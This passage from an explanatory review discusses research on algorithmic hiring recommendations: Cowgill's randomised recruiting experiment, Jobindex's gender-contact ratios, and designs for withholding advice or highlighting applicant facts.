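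*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports a randomised experiment at a large company hiring software engineers. An algorithm scored about 40,000 applicants and gave roughly 800 of them at least a 10% chance of a job offer. A random half of these 800 went straight to an interview. Recruiters, who did not know about the algorithm, screened the other half as usual. The interviewers did not know whether the algorithm or a recruiter had chosen each candidate.

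Candidates the algorithm chose but recruiters would have rejected were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer than candidates both would have chosen. They were also 18% more likely to accept the offer. The algorithm selected more people without referrals, experience or degrees from elite colleges, and more women and members of racial minorities. The paper is an unfinished draft, so its exact figures call for some caution. The main comparison is also between recruiters and an automated decision, because the interviews went ahead regardless of what recruiters thought.

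A smaller part of the experiment did test advice. Before the automatic interviews, the company told its screeners that the algorithm had recommended these candidates and asked whether they agreed. Excluding candidates who had withdrawn, they agreed with 85% of the recommendations. Screeners who didn't know the algorithm's choice approved 60% of the comparable group. Treating the recommendation as 100% approval gives an influence of (85 − 60) / (100 − 60), or about 0.63.

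The screeners had little reason to object, because the interview was going to happen anyway. They also saw only positive recommendations, so the result doesn't show whether they would have rejected someone because the algorithm recommended it. Still, their deference seems sensible, because their own ratings of the candidates somewhat predicted who would pass the interviews but added nothing once Cowgill accounted for the algorithm's score.

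Cowgill argues that the algorithm could be less biased than the recruiters whose past decisions it learned from because those recruiters were inconsistent. Suppose they usually reject graduates of little-known colleges but occasionally interview one for no consistent reason. If those few do well, an algorithm can learn that the recruiters were too strict. If the recruiters had rejected all such graduates, the algorithm would have had no interview results to learn this from.

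This suggests that following advice has a long-term drawback, because recruiters who agree with an algorithm nearly every time stop making the inconsistent decisions it learned from. The company would then have to deliberately interview some people against the algorithm's advice, or use an exploring algorithm like the one Li, Raymond and Bergman tested.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, published in March 2026, compares recruiting with and without an algorithm's suggestions at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment agency. It covers 58,765 jobs between April 2023 and July 2025. Recruiters looked at the suggestions for 37,070 of these jobs and skipped them for the rest. For each method, the researchers divided the rate at which women in the CV database were contacted by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates.

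| | Women's rate relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Recruiters searching without the algorithm | 0.813 |
| The algorithm's top suggestions, if contacted automatically | 0.699 |
| Recruiters using both | 0.854 |

The combination looks fairer than either method alone, but recruiters chose which method to use, so the jobs may have differed. The ratio also compares women with men across the whole database, including people unqualified for the job. Men have 81% of the CVs classed under electrical work, so a recruiter filling an electrician's job would contact fewer women even without any bias. If recruiters tended to skip the suggestions for jobs like that, the combined method would look fairer even if the suggestions had no effect on whom recruiters contacted.

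A comparison within the same jobs is more reliable. In jobs where recruiters looked at the algorithm's suggestions, automatically contacting its top candidates would have given a ratio of 0.710. Recruiters partly corrected the algorithm's bias, since the candidates they contacted from its list had a ratio of 0.791. The candidates they then found by searching the database themselves had a ratio of 0.876.

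It is unclear how they did this. The researchers suggest that recruiters may have been trying, perhaps unconsciously, to build a more diverse list. But Jobindex hides names, photos and gender in its search results, so recruiters would have had to guess candidates' gender from other details. Recruiters may instead have looked for qualifications that the algorithm undervalued and that women were more likely to have.

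The Jobindex recruiters behaved quite differently from the participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, who mostly reproduced the AI's bias. The recruiters also had more freedom, because they could look through 100 suggestions and then search for others, while the participants had five résumés and four minutes. Jobindex does not learn whom its clients hire, so what happened after the first contact is unknown.

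### Changing the advice

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) models how a company could design advice around the way its managers respond to it. In the model, the algorithm can recommend hiring an applicant, recommend against it, or give no recommendation. The manager knows things the algorithm doesn't, perhaps from an interview, and may follow the advice or ignore it.

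Companies usually have the algorithm recommend whatever it predicts is best, which makes sense if managers always comply. Suppose instead that a manager follows advice only when unsure, and is sure about 60 of 100 applicants and unsure about the other 40. The table shows how many decisions are correct with each of two invented algorithms.

| | Manager sure (60) | Manager unsure (40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
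| Manager alone | 51 | 20 | 71 |
| Algorithm A alone | 56 | 22 | 78 |
| Algorithm B alone | 40 | 32 | 72 |
| Manager with A | 51 | 22 | 73 |
| Manager with B | 51 | 32 | 83 |

Algorithm B is a better adviser than Algorithm A, although A is more accurate, because B is good at the cases where the manager needs help. Much of A's accuracy is in cases where the manager ignores the advice.

McLaughlin and Spiess had online participants make 25 hiring decisions about hypothetical applicants, with advice from algorithms built on different assumptions about when people follow advice. Participants did best with the one designed for people who follow advice only when uncertain. They outperformed both unaided people and the best algorithm alone, which makes this one of the few hiring experiments to find complementarity. This would be harder for an employer to reproduce, because it would first need to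 know where its managers are unsure and how often they are right. That requires decisions made without advice and a way to tell which hires turned out well.

Withholding advice is a simpler way to use the same knowledge. If managers judge career changers better than the algorithm does, the algorithm can give no recommendation for those candidates and leave the decision to the manager. Noti and Chen (2023), cited by McLaughlin and Spiess, found that people rely more on advice from an algorithm that sometimes withholds it, and that withholding it in the right cases can make people's predictions more accurate.

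However, if most strong applicants come with a recommendation to hire, a manager may doubt an applicant without one, even though the algorithm has recommended neither hiring nor rejecting them. This could matter a great deal when there are only four interview slots. Telling managers why some recommendations are missing might help.

Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, propose that the algorithm read the whole application and highlight a few facts for the manager instead of making a recommendation. The facts differ from one applicant to the next. If nearly every applicant has a degree, for example, the algorithm should mention degrees only for applicants who lack one. The manager can check each fact against the application and combine it with what they learned in the interview. A language model could choose the facts, and it couldn't invent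 any if the software copied them directly from the application.

The right choice of facts to highlight depends on how the manager interprets the ones left out. A "naive" manager assumes they are about average, while a "sophisticated" one also considers why the algorithm omitted them. Guo and Spiess show that highlighting designed for sophisticated managers can be extremely difficult to compute and can badly mislead naive ones. They therefore favour designing for naive managers, which is easier and usually works reasonably well for both.

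Highlighting has not been tested in the same way as selective recommendations. Guo and Spiess tried it on simulated readers, using data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul. Choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the losses from wrong estimates by more than half, compared with always showing the same facts. It also did better than showing all 43 facts other than the price, because some of the extra information misled the simulated readers.

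Real managers might not respond so well, since explanations did little to help Green and Chen's participants. Highlighting at least avoids double-counting, because the manager has no score to adjust. But the choice of facts can still steer the decision. If an algorithm highlights one applicant's employment gap and another's promotion, that selection will probably determine who gets the interview, even though both facts are true.
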